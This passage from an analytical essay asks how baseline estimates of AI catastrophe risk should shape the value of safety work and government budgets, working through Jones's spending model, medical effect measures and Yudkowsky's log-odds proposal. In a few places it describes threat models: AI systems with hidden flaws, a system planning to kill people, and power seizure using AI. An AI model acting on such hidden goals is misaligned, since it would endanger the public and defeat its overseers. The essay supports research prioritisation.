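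An author can avoid this ambiguity by starting from a specific route to catastrophe that the work would block. Suppose two people agree on a 0.5% chance that a developer causes a catastrophe by releasing an AI system with a hidden flaw that a certain test could have revealed. They also agree that a programme to develop the test would prevent this one time in ten, so both expect it to cut risk by 0.05 percentage points. One of them puts total AI risk at 1% and the other at 50%, because the second person sees many other routes to catastrophe that the test wouldn't affect. Their disagreement about the total doesn't change the cut, except that one of those other routes might lead to catastrophe anyway.

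This calculation still multiplies a probability by a fraction, but it uses the probability of catastrophe by one route, which both people agree on. If the second person's total were higher because they thought the hidden flaw was more likely to cause a catastrophe, the same one-in-ten success rate would give a larger reduction in percentage points.

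## What does the choice do to estimates of how much to spend?

A donor judging a single programme only decides whether to fund it, but a government also has to decide how much to spend, and the best amount depends on how risk reductions vary with the baseline risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that amount for the United States. His main results count only the interests of people alive today. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk.

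### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a representative person has an income y during a first period, which Jones sets at ten years. The person divides it between consumption, c, and spending to reduce AI risk, x. At the end of the period, an AI catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). If it doesn't happen, the person goes on to enjoy a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise:

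u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, and β discounts the future. More spending on safety reduces consumption now but improves the chance of surviving to enjoy V. At the best level of spending, the two effects of one more dollar balance:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the probability of death that the dollar removes, multiplied by the value of surviving. With s as the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges the condition as:

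s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c)c)

- η is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ(x) is the risk to be mitigated.
- The last factor is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

US policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones considers an elasticity of at least 0.01 plausible and uses 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be best.

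An elasticity of 0.01 means that doubling spending removes about 0.7% of the risk (1 − 2^−0.01), close to Wiblin's estimate of 1%. Jones describes it as a 0.01% fall in the probability of extinction when spending rises by 1%. If the baseline risk is 1%, a reader who took this to mean 0.01 percentage points would get an elasticity of 1 and a recommended budget many times larger. Jones gives no evidence for the 0.01, and Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts two question marks above the step that uses it.

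### The full model and its results

For the full calculation, Jones specifies how risk responds to spending. With r for the baseline risk and k for the effectiveness of spending, his function is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)r + φre^(−kx)

The first term is the part of the risk that no amount of money can remove, and the second is the part that spending can reduce. Jones sets the removable share, φ, at one half and assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, which would take a 1% risk to 0.75%. Over a ten-year period, this makes k about 6.9.

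He lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because he discounts the future. The table gives some of his results.

| Change from the default inputs | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline of 1%) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
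| Removable share of 20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Removable share of 80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a baseline between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

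Jones's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, has not changed between the first version in March 2025 and his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that spending at more than $310 billion and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones made a more modest claim at the end of his August 2025 slides, that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify.

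### One year's costs or ten?

The percentages in the table appear to be too high, because the model seems to count ten years of spending as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk. But Jones calculates that eliminating all of that risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending the first full year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which by the same calculation is worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP.

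The likely cause is that Jones measures the value of life in *years* of consumption but safety spending as a share of income over the whole *ten-year* period. Giving up 1% of income for a decade costs ten times as much as giving it up for a year, so the cost side of the first-order condition should be about ten times larger.

Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the baseline by ten. By this calculation, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year at a baseline of 10%, 8.3% at 5%, and nothing at 1%. The 1.8% from the rough estimate becomes a total for the decade, or about 0.18% a year.

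A rule from information security also suggests that the published budget is too large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, the best protective spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In Jones's model, a 1% risk to a life worth 120 years of consumption is an expected loss of about 1.2 years' GDP. The limit would be about 44% of one year's GDP, or 4.4% of GDP a year over the decade.

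Very large budgets can still be justified for people whose baseline is 5% or 10%, the medians in AI Impacts' last two surveys of machine-learning researchers. The comparison between proportional and absolute reduction still holds after the correction, because the correction changes the scale of the baselines but not the form of the equations.

### Where the baseline enters

Jones assumes proportional reduction, because both terms of his risk function are multiples of the baseline. Dividing the function by r gives:

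δ(x) / r = 1 − φ + φe^(−kx)

The right side doesn't contain r, so a given budget removes the same fraction of the risk at every baseline. Spending 15.8% of GDP removes a third of the risk whether the baseline is 1% or 10%.

The simulations rest on the same assumption. Jones gives the baseline, the removable share and the effectiveness of spending separate ranges, and a high baseline is no more likely than a low one to be paired with a low removable share. When he raises the top of the baseline range from 2% to 10%, the average budget rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP.

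His approximate solution shows how quickly the budget falls at lower baselines. It subtracts a term for the difficulty of reducing the risk from the value of eliminating the removable part:

s ≈ φr × 120 − 1/(ξT)

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the length of the period in years. With φ and ξ at one half and T at ten, the expression becomes 60r − 0.2. A baseline of 1% gives 40% of GDP, which Jones considers too large for the approximation to be valid. A baseline of 0.5% gives 10%, close to the exact value of 8.3%.

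In the approximation, the best budget falls to zero at a baseline risk of about 0.33%, where 60r − 0.2 = 0. This threshold follows from Jones's formula. He doesn't report it, but he does say that the best budget would be zero at a baseline of 0.1%. In the full model, the threshold is about 0.24%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.3% lies between the two thresholds, and the full model gives a best budget of about 2.7% of GDP at that estimate. After the correction for units, the thresholds rise to 3.3% in the approximation and 2.4% in the full model, so the best budget at the superforecasters' estimate would be zero.

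The budget reaches zero partly because, in Jones's full risk function, the first dollar has a limited effect. At a low enough baseline risk, even that dollar isn't worth spending. In the rough formula with a constant elasticity, each doubling of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk, so the first few dollars have a very large effect and the budget never falls to zero. A tenfold lower baseline reduces it about tenfold, from 1.8% to 0.18%.

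The two curves differ greatly at low levels of spending. If the United States spent $310 million a year on safety, or 0.001% of GDP, doubling that would remove only about 0.0035% of the risk in Jones's full function. The published estimates of 1–10% per doubling are hundreds or thousands of times higher. Someone who trusts those estimates should therefore reject the zero budget even if they accept the low baseline.

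The value of life affects the budget in the same way as the baseline, because the model multiplies the two. Halving either gives the same budget, 8.3%. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on the model, Judith Chevalier estimated how much the US government implicitly pays per life when it defends against asteroids. Assuming that about $3 billion of spending had halved the risk, she arrived at around $0.75 million, compared with Jones's $7.5 million. Entering her figure in Jones's model would cut the AI budget to zero at his default baseline, just as reducing that baseline to 0.1% would.

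Chevalier's figure reflects what the government has been willing to pay, which may be less than it should pay. She suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the expense to others because one country's spending protects everyone. Her estimate also depends on the reduction in risk being proportional. If the asteroid risk had been ten times higher and the same $3 billion had still halved it, the implied value of a life would have been $75,000.

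### The same budget at every baseline

Under absolute reduction, a budget x removes R(x) percentage points whatever the baseline, so the risk left is r − R(x). The first-order condition becomes:

u′(c) = R′(x)βV

People who agree on the value of life and on how many percentage points of risk each level of spending removes should choose the same budget, even if they disagree about the baseline risk, as long as each person's baseline is at least as large as the reduction.

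Lashkari rewrites the original condition to make the role of percentage points clearer. Spending should continue until an extra dollar per person lowers the risk of death by one divided by the value of a life. If a life is worth $10 million, the last dollar per person should lower the risk by one in ten million. For 340 million Americans, that means paying up to $340 billion per basis point of risk removed. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose costs no more than $40 billion per basis point by their estimates, well below that limit.

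The next table compares the two assumptions, using Jones's default inputs. The last column assumes that spending can remove at most 0.5 percentage points on the published scale, to match his function at a baseline of 1%. The second column gives the equivalent baselines after the correction for units, which would raise the maximum to 5 points. Apart from Jones's own results at baselines of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the figures are calculations from his equations.

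| Baseline, as published | Baseline, after correcting the units | Best yearly budget if spending removes a fixed share | Best yearly budget if spending removes fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0% of GDP | 3.2% of GDP |
| 0.3% | 3% | 2.7% | 13.2% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 20% | 23.2% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 32.6% | 15.8% |

On the published scale, a budget of 15.8% of GDP removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, so the budget in the last column falls only when the baseline risk is below 0.33%. At a baseline of 0.1%, spending 3.2% of GDP would remove the entire risk, so there would be no reason to spend more. Under proportional reduction, someone who starts from that baseline wouldn't spend anything. Switching to absolute reduction therefore raises the budget for people who think the risk is low and reduces it for people who think it is high.

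The 15.8% in the last column depends on the baseline used to set the number of points. If the same function matched Jones's at a baseline of 0.5% instead, the budget would be 8.3% for everyone whose baseline is at least 0.5%. If the units were corrected but the maximum stayed at 0.5 points, the budget would be zero for everyone. An error in the number of points would therefore affect all the budgets.

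The rough estimate also stays at 1.8% if the assumed risk is lowered from 1% to 0.1% and the elasticity is raised from 0.01 to 0.1. Similarly, a higher solvability score can offset a lower scale score in the 80,000 Hours framework.

### A model between the two assumptions

In Jones's model, safety spending doesn't affect how fast AI develops. Lashkari questions this separation, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an AI company has limited computing power, and safety research takes it either from customers or from work on making its systems more capable.

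Gan fixes the safety budget in advance and calculates its effect at two baseline levels of risk. In the main comparison, customers give up services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the computing power goes to safety research instead. This cuts a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. The first cut is 24 percentage points, or 32% of the risk, and the second is 11 points, or 44%, so both the number of points and the share of risk removed by the same effort vary with the baseline.

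It does remove nearly the same share of the cumulative hazard in both cases, about 48%. The cumulative hazard is the danger in each month added up over the whole period, and it equals −ln(1 − p) for a probability of catastrophe p. The shares are so close because Gan assumes that safety knowledge scales down all the danger that follows. The figures therefore follow from that assumption, and Gan describes them as a scenario built from judgements about risk.

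For a risk of a few per cent, the cumulative hazard and the probability are almost equal, so Gan's assumption gives nearly the same result as Jones's. Halving the hazard reduces a 1% risk to about 0.5%, but it reduces a 90% risk only to about 68%, a cut of less than a quarter. A pessimist who applied Jones's assumption to the 90% risk would expect the same work to halve it.

### Total spending and the value of the next person

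A large recommended budget doesn't imply that the next dollar or researcher will achieve much. Jones's results at his default baseline show this when the effectiveness of spending varies.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Effect of the first dollar, relative to the default | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 7.2% of GDP |
| 50% (default) | 1 | 15.8% |
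| 80% | 2.3 | 12.5% |

The budgets are Jones's, and the middle column is calculated from his risk function. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the first dollar achieves 2.3 times as much, but the best budget is smaller because further spending soon has little risk left to remove. At 20%, the best budget is also smaller than at 50%, because the problem is so hard that extra spending stops being worthwhile much sooner.

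The 80,000 Hours framework covers only how much one more worker would add to the present effort. That is useful for choosing a career, but is not enough to set a government's budget, which requires knowing at what level of spending to stop.

Disagreements about the baseline can also affect the value of the first dollar and the best budget to different degrees. Under proportional reduction, raising the baseline from 1% to 10% on Jones's published scale makes the first dollar ten times as valuable but raises the best budget only from 15.8% to about 40% of GDP. The budget rises more slowly because the removable risk shrinks as spending increases and people become less willing to give up further consumption. Near the threshold for spending anything at all, however, the budget is more sensitive to the baseline than the value of the first dollar is. Under absolute reduction, changing the baseline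 affects neither the value of the first dollar nor the best budget.

The value of joining a field also depends on how many other people will join. If a government adopted the best budget, the last dollar spent would produce exactly one dollar of benefit, whether the baseline was high or low. Someone who expects hundreds of others to start work soon should ask what they could add after those people have made the easiest progress. An easy problem may be nearly solved by then, so skills specific to it could lose much of their value by mid-career, while a harder problem would still need more people.

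## Does a higher risk estimate leave the achievable share unchanged?

In Jones's model, as in the 80,000 Hours scoring tables, an analyst can raise the risk estimate without changing the share of the risk that work on the problem removes. Whether that makes sense depends on why the estimate rose. An analyst who goes from 10% to 50% because companies now seem more likely to build dangerous AI systems may have no reason to change the share, but probably has one if the estimate rose because every promising method of controlling such systems has failed.

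### When the share stays the same

Doctors have a similar problem when they apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from that of the participants. In 1958, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed a way to decide which measure of the effect to apply to such patients. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, explains her reasoning with the polio vaccine. If the vaccine never causes polio, the percentage by which it reduces cases is the share of people it protects among those who would otherwise have caught polio. The percentage by which it raises the number of people *without* polio has no such meaning, because it also depends on how many people would have avoided polio anyway.

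*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) builds a causal model on this idea. Its example is penicillin, which can prevent rheumatic fever in patients with a streptococcal throat infection. In the simplest version, penicillin always prevents the fever if the patient has a susceptible strain of the bacterium, and never does otherwise. If 60% of infections involve a susceptible strain, penicillin cuts a 5% risk of rheumatic fever to 2% and a 1% risk to 0.4%.

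In the model, a treatment prevents the same share of cases in two groups with different baselines under these conditions:

- The factor that makes the treatment work, such as a susceptible strain, is equally common in both groups.
- The treatment never causes the outcome that doctors use it to prevent.
- Within each group, the factor is as common among people who would fall ill without treatment as among everyone else.

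Suppose a research programme would produce a control method that works on one in twenty of the AI designs that companies might choose. If the method works equally often on dangerous and harmless designs, and companies use it wherever it works, the programme removes 5% of the risk, whether that risk is high or low. Two people who agree about the method and disagree only about how likely companies are to build dangerous systems should therefore use the same figure for the share of risk removed.

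The condition about side effects fails if safety work also causes catastrophes, for instance by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. Sheps argued that harm needs a different denominator because it affects people who would otherwise have stayed well. Suppose the programme prevents 5% of catastrophes but causes one in 0.1% of the futures that would otherwise have been safe. If r is the baseline risk, the net reduction is 0.05r − 0.001(1 − r), which is 2.45 percentage points at a baseline of 50% and 0.41 points at 10%. At 1%, the programme raises the risk by about 0.05 points. The break-even baseline is about 2%, so the side effect may determine whether the programme is worthwhile for someone with a low risk estimate, even though someone with a high estimate can ignore it.

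Huitfeldt and colleagues give a medical example of how much the denominator can matter. A study in Israel reported that a COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. If that ratio holds for a patient with a baseline risk of 1%, the vaccine raises the risk to 3.2%. If the vaccine instead harms a fixed share of the people who would otherwise have stayed well, the same study implies a risk of about 1.003%.

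### Many routes to catastrophe

Huitfeldt and colleagues don't extend their argument for relative reductions to deaths from all causes, because a single treatment rarely protects a patient against every cause of death. An AI catastrophe is more like death from all causes than like rheumatic fever. It could result from a hidden flaw in a system or from a small group using AI to seize power, and a method that prevents one may not prevent the other.

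The share of the total risk that a programme removes is the average of the shares it removes on each route to catastrophe, weighted by each route's contribution to the total. The table below shows what four people should expect from a programme that prevents 10% of the catastrophes caused by hidden flaws and no others. It assumes that no future contains more than one route.

| View | Risk from hidden flaws | Risk from other routes | Total risk | Points removed | Share of the total removed |
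|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 4% | 6% | 10% | 0.4 | 4% |
| Every route is twice as likely | 8% | 12% | 20% | 0.8 | 4% |
| Hidden flaws are more dangerous | 14% | 6% | 20% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Other routes are more dangerous | 4% | 16% | 20% | 0.4 | 2% |

All four people agree about what the programme does, and three of them put the total risk at 20%. Proportional reduction is correct only for the person who doubles the risk from every route. As in the earlier example of a test for hidden flaws, a higher estimate of the risk from other routes leaves the cut in percentage points unchanged. A higher estimate of the risk from hidden flaws increases the cut proportionally more than it increases the total risk.

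A programme that cut the risk from every route by the same proportion would also cut all four totals by that proportion. Doubling everything the field does comes closer to this than doubling one research team, so the proportional assumption suits estimates for the whole field better than estimates for a single project.

### When alignment looks hard

People who give high estimates of AI risk often expect little from safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky has described how even successful research on the inner workings of AI systems might not help. In his scenario, researchers find signs that a system is planning to kill people, but nobody knows how to build one that isn't. The developer's managers find reasons to carry on, and if they did stop, a competitor would go ahead. Someone who reasons this way gives a high estimate partly because they think the research can achieve so little.

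Cotton-Barratt's threshold model helps to separate this kind of pessimism from others. Suppose two people each spread their estimate of the work alignment requires evenly over ten doublings of effort, and the work that will be done anyway covers five of them. If alignment requires special effort at all, there is a 50% chance that this work falls short. One person is sure that special effort is necessary, so they put the risk at 50%, while the other thinks there is a one in five chance that it is necessary, so they put the risk at 10%. Another doubling of effort cuts the first risk by 10 percentage points and the second by 2, which is a fifth of the baseline in both cases, as proportional reduction requires.

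The result is different if both people are sure that special effort is necessary but disagree about how much. An optimist thinks the planned work covers nine of the ten doublings, which leaves a risk of 10%. A pessimist thinks alignment is 256 times harder, so the same work covers only one doubling and leaves a risk of 90%. Each expects a further doubling to remove 10 percentage points, so the absolute reduction is the same, although it is all of the optimist's risk and only a ninth of the pessimist's.

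An even more pessimistic person might think that no achievable amount of work would reach the start of the range. The next doubling of work would then accomplish nothing, as in Kwa's exceptions for problems that nobody knows how to begin.

A low risk estimate can also come with a low achievable share. Someone may put the risk at 0.1% because they think faulty products don't sell, so companies will fix every fault that can be fixed. The remaining risk would then come mostly from faults that can't be fixed, and extra safety work would remove little of it. In that case, as the estimate falls, the value of the work falls faster than it would under the proportional assumption.

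There is almost no data on how closely pessimism and tractability go together, but three answers from the 2021 survey discussed earlier give a hint. The respondent who put the total risk from misaligned AI at 50% attributed 20 percentage points of it to too little research, compared with 25 for the respondent at 30% and 8 for the one at 10%. So the respondent at 50% thought research could remove less risk than the respondent at 30% did. Three answers can't establish a pattern, but the share of risk that research could remove doesn't look constant across them.

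### Avertable and unavertable risk

A single probability of catastrophe combines two quantities that matter differently to someone choosing how to spend money. One is the probability of a catastrophe that happens whatever anyone does, written u here. The other is the probability of a catastrophe that enough effort could avert, written a. The baseline is their sum:

r = u + a

If a doubling of resources removes a share g of the avertable part, it cuts the risk by g × a. As a share of the whole risk, the cut is:

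f = g × a / r

Two people could both put the risk at 50% and disagree about a by a factor of ten. In this example, a doubling costs $1 billion and removes 5% of the avertable part.

| | Mostly avertable | Mostly unavertable |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe whatever anyone does | 10% | 46% |
| Catastrophe that effort could avert | 40% | 4% |
| Points removed by a doubling | 2 | 0.2 |
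| Share of the total risk removed | 4% | 0.4% |
| Cost per basis point | $5 million | $50 million |

Even an exact figure for the total risk would not settle this disagreement. A sceptic who puts the total at 5% and thinks all of it is avertable should expect a doubling to remove 0.25 percentage points. That is more than the 0.2 points expected by the person who puts the total at 50% but thinks most of it is unavertable.

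Safety work can't avert more than the total risk, so a low risk estimate limits the value of the work, but a high estimate doesn't guarantee that the work is valuable. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might think the work could avert all fifty percentage points or almost none of them. Jones makes a similar distinction by using a parameter for removable risk.

How much of the risk is unavertable also depends on whose effort the analyst is considering. If no alignment researcher could prevent a catastrophe, governments might still avert it by agreeing to stop building the systems involved. Someone might put the risk at 50% because they are certain that such systems would be fatal and doubt only whether companies will get to build them. They should regard all of that risk as unavertable by research, but perhaps much of it as avertable by policy work. Research and policy work then need different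 values of f, even though the baseline risk is the same.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky has also suggested a unit of progress that fixes neither the share of risk removed nor the number of percentage points. In an essay posted on April Fools' Day, he wrote that humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would make no visible difference. He proposed that people measure how much they raise the log-odds of survival, and called this quantity "dignity".

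The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Yudkowsky measured the log-odds of survival in bits, where each additional bit doubles the odds. Gaining one bit lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to about 33%, or from 99% to about 98%.

*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* explains the proposal as one of three options for people who believe they can't make survival likely. They could change their psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could change their beliefs and become more hopeful. Or, as Yudkowsky suggests, they could change their goal from humanity's survival to increasing its log-odds, so that any amount of progress counts instead of only full success. The post calls changing goals risky.

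Another reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, assumes that the goal is to maximise log-odds. But it rejects the "dignity" mindset as demotivating and depressing, and so unlikely to help anyone reach that goal.

Some readers questioned the use of log-odds. One was unsure what they added to ordinary probabilities and had not seen any argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the difference to matter. Another reader replied by comparing alignment to a combination lock whose dials nobody can see. Someone who learns that the first digit is 3 has gained about 3.3 bits, because the chance of guessing the combination is now ten times higher. Two people can agree on this even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten, although the first would now put the chance of opening it at 1 in 100 and the second at 1 in a billion.

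A third reader applied the idea to two people who put the risk at 20% and 99%. Solving a major technical problem might lower their estimates to 10% and 98%. The first change halves the risk and the second removes about 1% of it, but both divide the odds of catastrophe by a little over two.

A useful measure of progress may not measure value. People who want humanity to survive should care about the probability of survival, and a gain of ten percentage points is worth ten times as much as a gain of one, whatever the starting probability. Yudkowsky's own account fits this. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort could change the probability most then.

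Treating log-odds as the goal can also lead to bad choices. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a project is equally likely to raise it to 30% or cut it to 0.1%. On average, the project raises the chance of survival to about 15%. Someone who averages the log-odds of the two results would reject it, because the bad result lowers the log-odds by more than the good result raises them.

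### Equal steps and unequal cuts

As a model of what safety work achieves, the proposal implies that the same effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount whatever the baseline. If L is the log-odds, now using natural logarithms, then:

L = ln(r / (1 − r))

dL/dr = 1 / (r(1 − r))

A small step s in log-odds therefore cuts the risk by approximately:

r(1 − r) × s

The table applies a step of 0.05, which is about 0.07 bits, and compares it with a proportional reduction of 5%.

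| Baseline risk | Points removed by a log-odds step of 0.05 | Share of the risk removed | Points removed by a proportional cut of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.05 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| 10% | about 0.45 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | about 1.25 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | about 0.45 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 99% | about 0.05 | 0.05% | 4.95 |

At low risk, 1 − r is close to one, so the cut is roughly r × s, which is the formula for proportional reduction with f equal to s. The odds of a rare event almost equal its probability, so reducing the odds by 5% reduces the probability by about 5%.

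At high risk, r is close to one and the cut is roughly (1 − r) × s, so the work raises the small chance of survival by a fixed proportion. If the risk is 99%, the chance of survival is 1%, and raising it by 5% adds 0.05 percentage points. The cut is largest at a baseline of 50%, and people who put the risk at 1% and at 99% should expect almost exactly the same benefit. This symmetry holds only for small steps. A full bit removes about 0.5 points from a 1% risk and 1 point from a 99% risk.

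The log-odds model barely narrows the gap between sceptics and moderates. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.3% and Ord's 10% differ by a factor of 33, and the risk reductions they imply still differ by a factor of 30. The model matters much more for disagreements between people who are already worried. Moving from 10% to 50% makes the work 2.8 times as valuable, compared with five times with a constant achievable share, and moving from 50% to 90% makes it less valuable. Between the lowest and highest published estimates, Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's, the factor falls from at least 9,990 to at least ten, and the work has very little value at either estimate.

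The model also links pessimism to tractability, because the share of risk removed falls as the baseline r rises. Its cuts are the same as removing 5% of an avertable part equal to r(1 − r). At a baseline of 50%, the avertable part is 25 percentage points, between the 40 and the 4 in the earlier example.

### Why the steps might be equal

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a reason why people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still agree on how far extra work raises the log-odds of success. Suppose alignment succeeds if research reaches a certain quality, and the quality it will reach follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal distribution. If extra work shifts the whole curve towards higher quality, the log-odds of success rise by the same amount whatever quality is required.

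The same reasoning works for doublings of effort if the logarithm of the effort required has a logistic distribution. Each doubling then divides the odds of failure by the same factor. This replaces the evenly spread difficulty in Cotton-Barratt's model with a distribution that peaks in the middle. An optimist thinks effort has passed the middle, so the remaining risk lies in the upper tail, and each doubling removes a nearly constant share of it. This tail is approximately a Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt considered for extreme ignorance. A pessimist thinks effort is still in the lower tail, where each doubling multiplies a small chance of success by a nearly constant factor.

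A disagreement about difficulty therefore leads to equal reductions in percentage points if difficulty is evenly spread, and to equal steps in log-odds if it is bunched in the middle. Nobody has data on the difficulty of alignment that could distinguish the two shapes, though a bell-shaped curve avoids the sudden edges of an even spread. Neither shape gives equal *shares* when people disagree about difficulty and the risk is high.

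The log-odds model doesn't fit every disagreement either. In that model, a treatment changes the log-odds by a fixed step, which is equivalent to a constant odds ratio (the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it). Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that a treatment that works for the same share of people in each group, as penicillin does, can't produce a constant odds ratio unless the groups have identical risks or the treatment has no effect.

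The difficulty is that the effect of a log-odds step depends on which risks an estimate averages over. Suppose someone's estimate of 50% reflects an even chance that alignment is easy, with a risk of 1%, and that it is nearly impossible, with a risk of 99%. A log-odds step of 0.05 removes about 0.05 percentage points in either case, and so about 0.05 points on average. Someone who puts the risk at 50% however hard alignment turns out to be would expect the same work to remove 1.25 points, 25 times as much. Proportional reduction doesn't have this problem, because 5% off both possibilities is 5% off their average. Statisticians call measures that don't average in this way non-collapsible.

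Uncertainty about whether companies will build dangerous systems raises a similar problem. Suppose safety research lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.05. If someone is certain that companies will build such systems and puts the overall risk at 10%, the research removes 0.45 percentage points. Someone else might arrive at 10% by combining about a 10% chance that companies build them with a 99% chance of catastrophe if they do. The research then reduces only the 99%, which lowers the overall risk by about 0.005 percentage points, about ninety times less. An analyst who uses the log-odds model should apply it to the risk that the work addresses and only then multiply by the chance that the danger arises.

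The upper limit on probabilities gives no reason to reject proportional reduction in AI risk, because a relative cut of 5% is possible at every baseline. The limit is a sound objection to a fixed relative increase, since doubling a 60% risk would give 120%. Some statisticians favour odds ratios because of this limit, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the argument that an odds ratio, unlike a relative risk, can stay the same across widely varying baselines.

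The baseline behind a published share matters more if a doubling lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every level of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects a doubling to remove 10% of it is assuming a log-odds step of about 0.2, which would remove about 18% of a 1% risk. If the same 10% came from someone who puts the risk at 1%, the implied step would remove only about 5% of a 50% risk. The published figures of 1–10% come from people with different baselines, so an analyst who applies one to a different baseline may be wrong by a factor of about two between 1% and 50%, and by far more near certainty.

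### Evidence from medical trials

Medical researchers can compare these measures across trials with different baseline risks. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses, which pool results from several trials. In about 40%, absolute differences varied more between trials than relative risks or odds ratios did, after allowing for chance, and in 10–15% they varied less.

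Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele used simulated trials to show that tests may detect variation more easily on one scale than on another. In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) argue that the absolute difference is the only measure that separates a treatment's effect from the baseline.

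*The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) claims that odds ratios don't depend on baseline risk. But Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Controversy and Debate*, looked at 40,243 meta-analyses and found that in most of them odds ratios tended to be higher where baseline risk was lower. They think there may be no measure that carries over reliably from one baseline risk to another.

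This evidence counts mildly against absolute reduction but doesn't settle which of the other two assumptions is right. It is also a weak guide to AI risk, because patients really do have different risks, while people who disagree about AI risk are estimating the same future. A patient's high risk is usually weak evidence about whether the drug works, but a high estimate of AI risk may rest on doubts about whether efforts to reduce it would work.

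## How do other risks and later centuries change the value of a reduction?

Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point is worth less if something else is likely to end humanity anyway. Background risk is the danger from causes, or in periods, that a piece of work doesn't affect.

A reader of Linch's proposal for a 0.01% fund used a project that eliminates a 1% risk to show how other risks change the value of a reduction. If humanity faces no other danger, the project raises its chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. If other, independent dangers carry a combined risk of 99%, the project raises the chance of survival only from 0.99% to 1%. That gain of one basis point just meets the fund's minimum.

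The reader therefore preferred to measure the proportional increase in the chance of survival, which is about 1% in both cases. If a is the risk that the project reduces and b is the background risk, the chance of surviving both is (1 − a)(1 − b). Reducing the first risk by d raises this chance by d(1 − b), which is a proportional increase of d / (1 − a), regardless of b. Linch found the argument reasonable, and had chosen basis points partly for simplicity and partly to ease comparison with other funders.

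People who disagree about other dangers can therefore agree on the proportional increase. They should still disagree about the project's value, because a gain of 100 basis points adds a hundred times as much to humanity's chance of a future as a gain of one basis point.

At less extreme levels of risk, other dangers in the same century make little difference to the value of a reduction, but dangers in later centuries can matter far more. Ord's estimates of one in six for all existential risks and one in ten for AI imply a risk of about 7% from everything else, if the risks are independent. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point then raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.93 points. The philosopher Adam Elga agreed in a forum discussion that such effects are modest when humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving each risk.

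### The same risk every century

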